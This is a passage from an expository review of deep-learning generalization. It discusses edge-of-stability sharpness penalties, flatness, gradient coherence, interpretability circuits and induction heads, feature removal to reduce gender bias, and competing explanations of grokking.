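Here L is the training loss, S is the sharpness, ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The second term acts as a penalty on sharpness, although nobody added one to the loss. Its strength follows from the requirement that the sharpness stay at 2/η:

σ² = 2 · (∇S · −∇L) / |∇S|²

This amounts to removing from each step the part that would increase the sharpness. A more general version covers swings in several directions. The derivation is informal, but its predictions were accurate. For a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the predicted path stayed close to the real one, while the path without the penalty drifted away.

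Small batches may favor flat regions for a related reason. Their noise makes the weights jitter, and averaging the gradient over any such jitter adds a similar curvature penalty. Smaller batches are noisier, so the penalty should be stronger. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that links both small batches and high learning rates to flatter solutions. Cohen and colleagues analyze only full-batch training and leave the extension to random batches open.

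### Does flatness predict generalization?

Flat solutions seem safer because the test loss is a slightly different function from the training loss, so its minimum may be in a slightly different place. That shift raises the test loss less where the surface is flat.

The standard objection is that we can change the flatness of a network without changing what it computes. Take a model that outputs a·b·x, trained with half the squared error on one example whose input and correct output are both 1. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function and fit the example perfectly. The sharpness at a fitting solution is a² + b², which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. Weights can be rescaled in the same way in networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Chatterjee and Zielinski cite a proof by Dinh and colleagues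 (2017) that rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp.

One reply is to measure curvature relative to the size of each weight. This relative sharpness is 2 for both solutions in the example, so the objection no longer applies. Another reply is that gradient descent depends on the scale of the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on ordinary sharpness is 20, so training could settle at the first solution but not at the second. This difference can't explain generalization here, because both solutions make the same predictions.

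The evidence that flatness predicts generalization is mixed at best. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested scale-adjusted measures of sharpness on image and language networks, including transformers, and found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalization overall. It mostly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on data unlike their training data. Chatterjee and Zielinski cite a large study by Shallue and colleagues (2019) that found no clear connection between batch size and the generalization gap, which weakens the argument for small batches.

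Flatness can't explain which solution training chooses in linear regression, because the loss has the same curvature everywhere. The memorizing weights (1, 1, 0) are as flat as (1/3, 1/3, 2/3).

### Which examples benefit at the edge of stability?

A single sharpness value for the whole network may also hide differences between examples. Kwag and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell cars from trucks, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and full-batch gradient descent. They tracked four groups of 50 images:

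- typical images with correct labels
- images near the boundary between the classes
- "input-outliers", which they made by moving typical images far away from the other class in pixel space
- "output-outliers", typical images with the wrong label

When the network reached the edge of stability, they split the run into two copies. One kept the learning rate of 0.01, and the other halved it, which raised the sharpness limit from 200 to 400 and moved that copy away from the edge. They compared the copies once their step sizes had added up to the same total, so the copy with the smaller learning rate took more steps.

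Staying at the edge reduced the loss faster on both kinds of outlier and more slowly on the typical and boundary images. This can happen because the sharpness penalty adds a push towards lower sharpness to every step, which helps a group only if it also reduces that group's loss. The groups that gained had a large average gradient, with much of it along the sharpest direction. Shortly after the network reached the edge, that direction accounted for 68 percent of the squared gradient length for input-outliers, 47 percent for output-outliers, 9 percent for boundary images and 2 percent for typical images.

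Kwag and colleagues then tested whether the input-outliers had an advantage because they were unusual or because their gradients agreed. They had originally shifted all the outliers in a class in the same direction. This time they shifted each image just as far, but in its own random direction. The outliers' influence on the sharpest direction fell about tenfold, and most of their advantage disappeared.

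Averaging explains the drop because it preserves a component that all the gradients share but shrinks unrelated ones. A small group therefore needs agreement among its gradients, as well as distance, to dominate the sharpest direction. But the test can't fully separate agreement from its source, because randomizing the directions also removed a feature that the images had in common, which had provided an easy way to fit them all.

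Agreement between gradients isn't enough either, because their size also matters. When Kwag and colleagues switched from squared error to cross-entropy, the input-outliers' gradients still pointed along the sharpest direction but became tiny once the network predicted their labels with high confidence. The mislabeled images, whose gradients stayed large, then had the advantage.

This result is mixed for the coherence theory. It confirms that agreement between gradients affects what a network learns, but the agreement that mattered was within groups that each made up 0.5 percent of the data, and one of those groups had only wrong labels. The network learned the typical images more slowly, although one would expect them to have the most in common with the rest. An average over the whole training set, such as α, would not show this.

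It is unclear how far the effect extends. It also appeared in a small convolutional network and a small ResNet, though not always for the same group. On small ImageNet pictures, it held with two or three classes but not with five or ten. The evidence about new data is even weaker, with only one run per comparison. In a cat-and-dog task where boundary images dominated the sharpest direction, staying at the edge made the network more accurate on boundary images whose pixels had been changed to mislead it. When outliers dominated, staying at the edge made the network less accurate on them.

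### Alternatives to coherence, or part of it?

For linear models, the minimum-norm result and the coherence account largely describe the same process, since shared features allow shorter solutions. They diverge when the update rule changes. With the median gradient, the six-feature model uses only the shared feature and does better on the held-out example, even though the squared length of its weights is 1 instead of 0.8. In this case, at least, relying on the shared feature matters more for generalization than having short weights.

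The coherence account is incomplete without feature learning and depth, which explain how a modest advantage for a shared direction can grow during training and why the outcome depends on the starting scale. Measuring α at a single step does not show this.

Flatness is the most plausible rival explanation. Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that it is secondary to the relationship between examples. They would expect a network to generalize better when each example has a sharp minimum but the minima coincide than when the minima are shallow but far apart. Flatness of the overall loss might then be a by-product of agreement between examples. Kwag and colleagues' results suggest that agreement and flatness affect each other, because agreement within a group of examples shapes the sharpest direction, and the limit on sharpness then changes which groups the network learns.

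Full-batch training with steps small enough to stay below the edge of stability would help separate the two explanations, because it has no curvature penalty from oscillations or batch noise. Chatterjee and Zielinski predict that a network trained this way on ImageNet would still generalize significantly. If it did about as well as a network trained normally, these curvature effects could explain little of why deep networks generalize.

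## What do features and circuits explain about generalization?

On the real six-feature set, gradient descent finds the weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.8), although the memorizing weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) fit equally well. We can tell the two models apart by setting the sixth input to zero. The first model's output on example 1 then drops from 1 to 0.2, while the second model's output stays at 1. Only the first model relies on the shared feature, so we should expect only that model to do well on new examples.

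Interpretability researchers run similar experiments on large networks. They change something inside a trained network and measure how its output changes to work out what the network relies on.

### Finding features

Much of this research concerns transformers, the networks behind language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of activations for each. Its attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and its MLP blocks process each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

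Single neurons are hard to interpret because the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features as directions in the activations, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε

Each v is a direction that represents one feature, and its coefficient f, which is never negative, measures how strongly the feature is present. The vector b is constant, and ε is what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training penalizes large errors and large values of f, so only a few features are active at once. For Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used 64 times as many features as the activation vector has entries. After training, a person can label a feature by reading the texts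 that activate it most.

Activations can contain information that the network never uses, so a label like "plural noun" only records a correlation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore add two conditions for activations to count as representing a property. Removing the information must make the network worse at its task, and inserting it from another input must make the network treat the current input as if it had that property. Testing both conditions requires intervening on the activations, which makes the explanation causal.

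### From features to circuits

Features describe activations in isolation, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, so explaining a behavior also requires knowing how they interact. The usual method is activation patching. To study how a model chooses between "is" and "are", we run it on "The teacher" and on "The teachers" and save the activations. We then run it on "The teacher" again, but replace one activation a with its value from the plural run. If m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", then

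effect of a = m(singular input, with a from the plural run) − m(singular input)

A large positive effect means that this activation helps the model distinguish plural subjects from singular ones. Researchers also use ablation, which sets the activation to zero or to its average.

Testing every component this way is slow, so most large studies estimate the effects with a gradient:

effect of a ≈ (gradient of m with respect to a) · (plural value of a − singular value of a)

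As with saliency maps, the weights stay fixed, so this gradient describes the trained network and not how it learned.

The components with the largest effects, and the connections between them, form the circuit. Researchers check the circuit by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the behavior remains, which they call faithfulness. Marks and colleagues needed about 100 features to recover most of Pythia-70M's performance at choosing the right verb form, but about 1,500 neurons to recover half. This comparison somewhat favors features, because the feature circuits could also include the autoencoder's errors, each of which is a whole vector.

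### A circuit that continues repeated sequences

Induction heads are the clearest example of a circuit whose structure shows why it generalizes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers work together. Suppose a text contains the made-up words "zib mor", each a single token, and much later "zib" again.

1. The first head copies the identity of each token into the position after it. The position of "mor" now also contains the information that "zib" came before.
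2. The second head, the induction head, looks for positions whose previous token matches the current one. It finds "mor" and makes the model more likely to output "mor" next.

Neither step depends on the specific tokens, so the circuit works on pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. A lookup table would need a separate entry for each pair, or 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

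The mechanism also explains some mistakes. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. The models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Researchers find induction heads by repeating a sequence of random tokens, so that memorized phrases can't help. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses sequences of 128 tokens and counts a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it gives more than 0.3 of its attention to the token that should come next (chance is about 0.008).

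In small models without MLP blocks, Olsson and colleagues found that removing these heads eliminated almost all of the benefit of more preceding text. One-layer models, which can't chain two heads, never formed the circuit. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could combine neighboring tokens, one-layer models gained the ability too. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational.

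Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) tested generalization more directly in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*. They trained small transformers on sequences that contained a repeated segment of 10 to 19 tokens, then tested them on segments of 25 tokens with different token frequencies. A two-layer network first learned which tokens were common, but this helped only on data like the training data. After about 2,000 steps, it abruptly learned to copy and did well on both kinds of data. A one-layer network learned only the token frequencies.

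The result depended on how varied the training data were. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool of fewer than 740, the two-layer network did not learn the rule within 20,000 steps. With small pools, it memorized the segments instead, and its attention patterns looked very different, so in this case the difference between memorizing and generalizing is visible in the mechanism.

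Song and colleagues also removed induction heads from large language models and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing 250 induction heads from Llama2-70B cut its accuracy from 59 to 1 percent, while removing 250 random heads cut it to 50 percent. Llama3-70B fell from 89 to 51 percent, compared with 87 percent for random heads, but it lost nothing when they removed only the top 100 induction heads. On some simpler tasks, removing these heads had little effect with ordinary prompts but made performance much worse when arbitrary symbols replaced the names or labels. Song and colleagues suggest that models can rely on memorized facts when a prompt is familiar. If so, a circuit that seems unimportant on ordinary inputs may still matter for generalization.

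### Circuit stability

If a model has learned a general method, it should use the same circuit for short and long versions of a problem. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turned this idea into a measure. Sun gives each connection e in the network a score,

c(e) = average of (loss with e ablated − ordinary loss)

and calls the full list of scores a soft circuit. To compare two subtasks, such as adding two-digit numbers and adding three-digit numbers, Sun ranks the connections by score for each one and computes the correlation between the rankings. A model is ε-circuit stable if the average correlation between subtasks exceeds ε for every way of dividing up the task that the researcher considers. Two subtasks have equivalent circuits if their correlation reaches a chosen threshold.

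Sun first studied how Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 subtasks, one for each pair of lengths. With a threshold of 0.6, the subtasks fell into about five groups, and problems with a longer first number were mostly in a different group from problems with a longer second number. A model that had learned that a + b equals b + a would not need separate circuits for these. The model also got 63 percent right when the first number had six digits and the second had three, but 41 percent in the opposite order. Accuracy fell from 67 percent for two six-digit numbers to 22 percent when the second had seven digits, and these two subtasks were also in different groups.

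Still, a shared circuit did not guarantee success. Problems with two numbers of equal length, from two to eight digits, formed one group, yet accuracy fell from 94 to 22 percent over that range. Sun reports that accuracy within groups declined predictably, with smooth curves that explained over 99 percent of the variation in two cases. But those curves had up to three adjustable parameters and were fitted to only eight points, and Sun did not test them on longer numbers.

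The second case study examined how phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, evaluates logical expressions. When an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, adding parentheses never changes the answer, but the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and adding them lowered its performance by 40 percent. When an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer. For example, "(not True) and False" is false, but "not (True and False)" is true. The model again used different circuits with and without parentheses, but its accuracy was about the same.

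Low stability therefore accompanied poor generalization in one case and good generalization in the other. Sun explains this by arguing that stability is desirable only where the subtasks call for the same method. That is reasonable, but a researcher then has to know the right method before using stability to make predictions. Sun also measured circuits and accuracy on the same subtasks, so the results show that circuits correspond to accuracy on those subtasks, but not that stability can be used to predict accuracy on longer or recombined inputs.

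*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) comes closer to forecasting generalization. It identifies features that cause a model's correct answers on familiar inputs, then uses them to predict whether the model will be right on inputs from a different distribution. Across five tasks, these features predicted correctness better than features without a causal role.

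### Removing features that should not matter

Marks and colleagues used features to change how a classifier generalizes. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women. Every training example therefore supported classifying by gender as strongly as by profession. A method that keeps widely shared gradients would have no basis for favoring one over the other.

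Marks and colleagues trained a simple classifier on biased data to predict profession from the activations of Pythia-70M, and found a circuit of 67 features that contributed to its decisions. A person inspected each feature and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as features that promoted words associated with women. The researchers set those features to zero, then retrained the classifier on the same biased data. They did the same with Gemma-2-2B, where 43 of 46 features seemed irrelevant.

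The table shows accuracy in percent on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender" is how often the classifier picks the profession that went with the person's gender in the training data, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
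|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any removal | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Irrelevant features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

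Removing random features changed almost nothing, so the improvement depended on which features were removed. After retraining, both classifiers were about as accurate overall as ones trained on balanced data, though neither was trained on any male nurses or female professors. Removing neurons worked much less well. Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to pick the 55 Pythia neurons most responsible for the reliance on gender, but removing them raised profession accuracy only to 75.5 percent.

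This is strong evidence that the gender features caused the errors on new data. It is weaker evidence about why networks generalize without help, because the person supplied a fact that was not in the training data, that gender should not matter. The bias was also easy to recognize.

### Do the same circuits recur?

Circuits would be more useful for explaining generalization if a finding in one model also held for others. In an earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found encouraging evidence of this. They followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training.

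Their most detailed case was the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Some attention heads detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name or suppress the repeated one. In Pythia-160M, one of the copying heads suddenly stopped copying after about 30 billion training tokens, but the model still performed the task because other heads compensated. The main steps of the algorithm stayed important throughout training and in the larger models. The algorithm was therefore more stable than the heads that carried it out, at least for a simple task in a single model family.

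Later findings are more mixed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares copies of Pythia-14M trained from different random starting weights. Attention heads that attend to the previous token appeared at similar times in each copy, but not in the same places. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examines tasks that combine several skills in three kinds of model with about a billion parameters. The circuits differed between architectures, which suggests that a circuit found in one model family may not carry over to another.

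In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether a task's circuit stays the same from one example to the next, across six tasks in five models. When they built circuits from whole heads and MLP blocks, the components that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up 88.6 percent of each example's circuit. But these circuits were not specific to the task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of neurons were more task-specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but the common neurons made up only 3.9 percent of each example's circuit. Sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in a preliminary test.

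In defense of circuits, Li and Subramani reply that models may reuse the same parts for many tasks because those parts are general, and that this reuse could itself help models generalize. Induction heads are a plausible example. But a shared part could also do something every task needs, such as basic input processing, so overlap alone doesn't show that a model uses the same algorithm for two tasks.

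### Is there one correct circuit?

Several different circuits can explain the same behavior equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows this in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Multiple circuits reproduced each network's behavior, and a single circuit could have multiple interpretations. In large models, the circuit found also depends on the method used. Li and Subramani found that two standard methods produced circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. Circuits that one of these methods found for two *different* tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

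One reply is that circuits with different connections may still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

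This reply doesn't cover every case. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), different but defensible choices of analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that separate sets of neurons can each perform the same function, especially when the model has low confidence in its answer. Two ways of disabling the same neurons also gave completely different results.

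Having more than one explanation of a network matters most for generalization when the explanations make different predictions about new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one that also matches its intermediate steps. A lookup table and an induction circuit can give the same outputs on every tested sequence, but only the circuit works on new pairs. Matching outputs on familiar data is therefore weak evidence for a claim about generalization.

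### Incomplete and narrow explanations

Even a correct circuit may leave out much of what the network does. Marks and colleagues interpreted circuits for choosing a verb after phrases like "The girls that the teacher sees". To keep the number of features manageable, they used circuits that recovered only about 21 percent of the models' performance. The way a circuit is evaluated can hide such gaps. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of the selected components, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

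Most published circuits also explain a narrow behavior, often a single sentence pattern. To cover more behaviors, Marks and colleagues automated the search for circuits. They sorted Pythia-70M's predictions on a large collection of text into groups, in some cases by the similarity of their training gradients, and found circuits for thousands of groups. Some groups that looked uniform combined different mechanisms. In one, the model continued numbered lists partly by following number order and partly by copying earlier patterns. Evaluating circuits at this scale remains an open problem.

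### Why did training produce this circuit?

A description of a finished mechanism doesn't explain why training produced it, even for the modular addition circuit, which researchers have worked out in unusual detail. Similarly, the induction circuit shows why a network can copy new sequences. But memorization fits the training data too, so the circuit doesn't explain why Song and colleagues' network learned it when trained on a varied pool of segments and memorized the segments when the pool was small.

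Ayonrinde and Jaburi would reply that this is a demand for a different kind of explanation. They think interpretability should explain how a network generalizes and in which ways, by tracing the causes of its outputs step by step. That fairly describes what circuits can do, but it doesn't answer the question about training.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also tries to answer that question. It traces induction heads back to the training examples that helped form them, and tests the link by changing the training data. In a model with 14 million parameters, these changes strengthened or weakened some induction heads but had little effect on others.

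## Why do some networks generalize long after they have memorized?

In most training runs, a network learns general patterns and memorizes individual examples at the same time, which makes the two hard to study separately. They are easier to separate in grokking, where a network fits its training data, does badly on held-out data for a long time, and then improves. Interpretability researchers have looked inside networks during this delay, and theorists of training have tried to derive the delay from how gradients act.

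### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 50 is 13 modulo 97. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it has to learn from the equations how numbers are related, such as that 12 comes after 11.

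In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the division table and held out the rest. Training accuracy was close to 100 percent within 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. Held-out loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, then fell. They used no weight decay in this run because they wanted to show how late generalization can begin. In other runs, weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most other changes they tried.

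The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues trained networks on 25 to 30 percent of the table. In that range, removing one percentage point of the table increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent, so going from 30 to 25 percent would multiply it by five to eight. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy rose at almost the same time. On a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalized in the time allowed, even with 95 percent of the table.

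### A network that adds with sines and cosines

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained the network, a one-layer transformer, to add numbers modulo 113 using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network places the numbers on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the wrap-around takes care of itself. For a whole-number frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. To add a and b, the network does the following:

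1. The embedding, which turns each symbol into a vector, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

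4. It adds up these scores over several frequencies.

The score in step 3 is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer, but sometimes only slightly. With k = 1, the next number gets 0.998. Using several frequencies together separates the answers much better. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, their scores would add up to 5 for the right answer and about −2 for the next number.

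The same steps work for any a and b, including pairs that were not in the training set, for which a memorized table has no entries.

Nanda and colleagues checked that the network relies on this method. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 percent. When they deleted the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines from the MLP activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than if the network gave all 113 answers the same probability.

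### Progress before the jump

They then used the circuit to define two measures of how the network changed during training. Restricted loss is the loss with only the five key frequencies kept in the output, so it tracks how good the general circuit is. Excluded loss is the training loss with only those frequencies removed, so it tracks how well the network could do by memorization alone.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
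|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low and flat | rises | starts to fall | high and flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During the middle phase, the ordinary loss curves barely change, but the network's performance on its training set depends increasingly on the sines and cosines. The general circuit has therefore mostly formed before test performance jumps.

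Test performance stays poor in the meantime because the memorized solution is still there. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes it as adding noise that outweighs the general solution's output. Suppose the general solution puts the right answer 5 points ahead, and the memorized solution adds errors of around 10 points on unseen pairs. Most of the network's answers will be wrong until those errors shrink. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the total size of the weights fell sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay was removing the memorized solution.

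One has to know the finished circuit to define the measures, and Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when the jump would come. The measures also don't transfer well between tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) finds that a good sign of progress in modular addition is that a few frequencies come to dominate. For multiplication, a better sign is that the weights become mostly sines or mostly cosines.

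### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that training replaces a memorizing circuit with a general one, even though both fit the training data, because the general circuit produces equally large scores from smaller weights. They call this efficiency. The cross-entropy loss always rewards a larger score for the right answer, and weight decay penalizes large weights. Training can therefore lower the total of the loss and the weight penalty by shifting weight from the memorizing circuit to the general one.

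In a model like the six-feature one, memorizing m examples takes weights with a total squared length of m, while the shared feature alone can fit them all with a squared length of 1, however large m is.

For generalization to come late, the general circuit must be slower to learn as well as more efficient. If it were only more efficient, the network could use it from the start. Varma and colleagues built a small simulation in which two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorizing, compete through adjustable weights. It grokked when the general table was both more efficient and slower to learn. Test loss never fell when they made the general table less efficient, and it fell immediately when they made both tables equally fast to learn.

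If memorization becomes less efficient as data are added, there should be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. This leads to some unusual predictions, which Varma and colleagues tested mainly on addition modulo 113:

- **Ungrokking.** A network that has learned the general solution should go back to memorizing if training continues on a small enough subset of the data. It did. Test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero once the subset was below a certain size.
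- **No effect of weight decay on the threshold.** Stronger weight decay makes both circuits more costly, so it shouldn't change which one wins. The accuracy curves for different strengths almost coincided.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, one of them at 83 percent. The theory allowed this but didn't require it.

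Ungrokking is the most impressive of these. If training merely moved at random until it found the general solution and then stayed there, the network would not lose that solution when trained further on a smaller set. New examples can't have overwritten what the network had learned, because the smaller set contained none.

The account has two gaps. The first is that it relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues' most famous run had none. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent's own bias towards some solutions also favors efficient circuits, but more slowly. The evidence is mixed. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularization. But in the forum discussion *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, the researchers Kaarel and Dmitry report that well-designed networks often learn modular addition quickly without any. In those experiments,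 the choice of optimizer and a high learning rate also strongly affected whether the network generalized at all, which an account based only on the size of the weights doesn't explain.

The second gap is that Varma and colleagues don't explain why the general circuit is slower to learn. Its slowness is also hard to explain with the theory of gradient coherence. According to that theory, the network should move first in a direction that helps thousands of examples, but here it memorizes first.

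Kaarel and Dmitry's discussion contains a plausible answer. At random starting weights, the gradients towards the many possible general circuits mostly cancel. Once one circuit has begun to form by chance, the gradients from different examples tend to strengthen it together. A circuit also has several parts, and each part is of little use until the others exist. The same is true of the paired weights in the deep version of the six-feature model. Coherence may therefore explain why the general circuit grows quickly once it has begun to form, but not how long it takes to begin.

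### Pope's hypothesis and Shah's reply

Before anyone had worked out the addition circuit, Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, combined circuits with gradients in an explanation of generalization. Pope suggested that gradient descent prefers general circuits because they make correct predictions on more of the training data and so receive reinforcement more often. For example, a network that has to remember two equations could use a separate attention head for each or a single head for both. Each separate head gets reinforcement from only one equation, and training on everything else weakens it, whereas the shared head gets twice as much reinforcement.

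"General" here refers only to how many training examples a circuit handles, so this idea is close to gradient coherence, described in terms of circuits. Pope expected small circuits to merge step by step into larger ones until a single circuit represented the true rule.

Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the circuit-efficiency paper, disagreed about the steps. Shah thought a network never becomes fully confident in its memorized answers, because only one example supports each. Training then moves more or less at random until it reaches the general solution, where confidence can rise quickly. Shah also wanted an explanation that would not apply to language models, because they don't usually show grokking. Gradual merging may be how most networks learn, but a simple arithmetic task might have only two solutions with nothing in between.

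Shah suggested testing whether a much higher learning rate speeds up the rest of training, as it should if the network has already found the general solution and only tiny gradients are holding it back. Tom Lieberum tried this on modular addition, and a tenfold increase shortened the grokking stage from about 1,700 steps to 150. But raising the rate never worked on permutations, and on modular division, a fivefold increase at the start of grokking destroyed the progress. In Pope's runs, a fiftyfold increase helped, but a tenfold one prevented convergence. Shah concluded that the prediction had failed. Pope had never thought that faster convergence would favor either account.

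Later work partly supports both Pope and Shah. Nanda and colleagues found slow growth rather than a lucky discovery, which favors Pope. But they describe one general circuit displacing a memorized solution, which is closer to Shah's two solutions than to Pope's series of mergers. Varma and colleagues saw some runs near the critical size improve in several stages. They speculate that increasingly efficient general circuits were replacing each other, which would partly support Pope's account.

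### From fixed features to changing ones

Other explanations are based on training dynamics. One proposal is that grokking is a late switch from lazy training to feature learning. The network first fits the training data using its random starting features, which are poor for the task, and its features change only later. Large starting weights should therefore lengthen the delay before generalization.

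Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) report results in *Omnigrok* that fit this, although they explain them by the size of the weights. They produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Varma and colleagues say the method for non-arithmetic data was to start from very large weights. The network then memorizes quickly, but regularization takes a long time to shrink the weights enough for it to generalize.

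Litman and Guo treat a network's outputs on all its training examples as a single point in a space with one dimension per output. They divide the directions in this space into a signal channel, where training has reduced the loss, and a reservoir, where it has not. They describe grokking as signal moving from the reservoir into the signal channel. In their theory, nothing in the reservoir can affect test predictions, so a correct pattern there doesn't help until the tangent kernel changes and training can act on it. Their optimizer shortens the delay before generalization on modular division, which shows that changing the updates can speed up grokking, but not that grokking happens because signal moves in this way.

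Error in the reservoir is still error on the training set, and a network that has memorized the training set has very little error left. The migration account can therefore be right only if this small remaining error matters a great deal for performance on new data.

### A long delay without any change of features

Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, builds on Litman and Guo's theory and proves that such a remainder can be enough, even if the features never change. The proof uses a linear model with two training outputs. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps fits one of them at a fast rate κ_f and the other at a slow rate κ_s, and test predictions depend only on the slow one. If the targets are a and b, the losses at time t are

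training loss = ½(a²e^(−2κ_f t) + b²e^(−2κ_s t))

test loss = ½c²b²e^(−2κ_s t)

where c sets how strongly the slow output affects the test prediction. Suppose b is small. Training loss then reaches a low threshold as soon as the fast part is gone, even if the slow part has hardly changed. The test loss has to wait for the slow part, which takes a time proportional to 1/κ_s. As κ_s approaches zero, the delay grows without limit while the time to reach low training loss stays bounded.

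This gives a long delay but not a sudden jump, because the test loss falls smoothly from the start. For the jump, Amir keeps the same training problem and turns the test into a classification task. Test inputs z lie between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, and the right class is the sign of z. The model's score is

z(1 − 2e^(−κ_s t)) + ¼e^(−κ_f t)

and its prediction is the sign of that score. The following values are for κ_f = 1, κ_s = 0.1, a = 1 and b = 0.1, with z itself as the target for the test loss.

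| Time | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 4.70 | 0% |
| 2.2 | 0.009 | 3.01 | 0% |
| 6.9 | 0.0013 | 1.17 | 0% |
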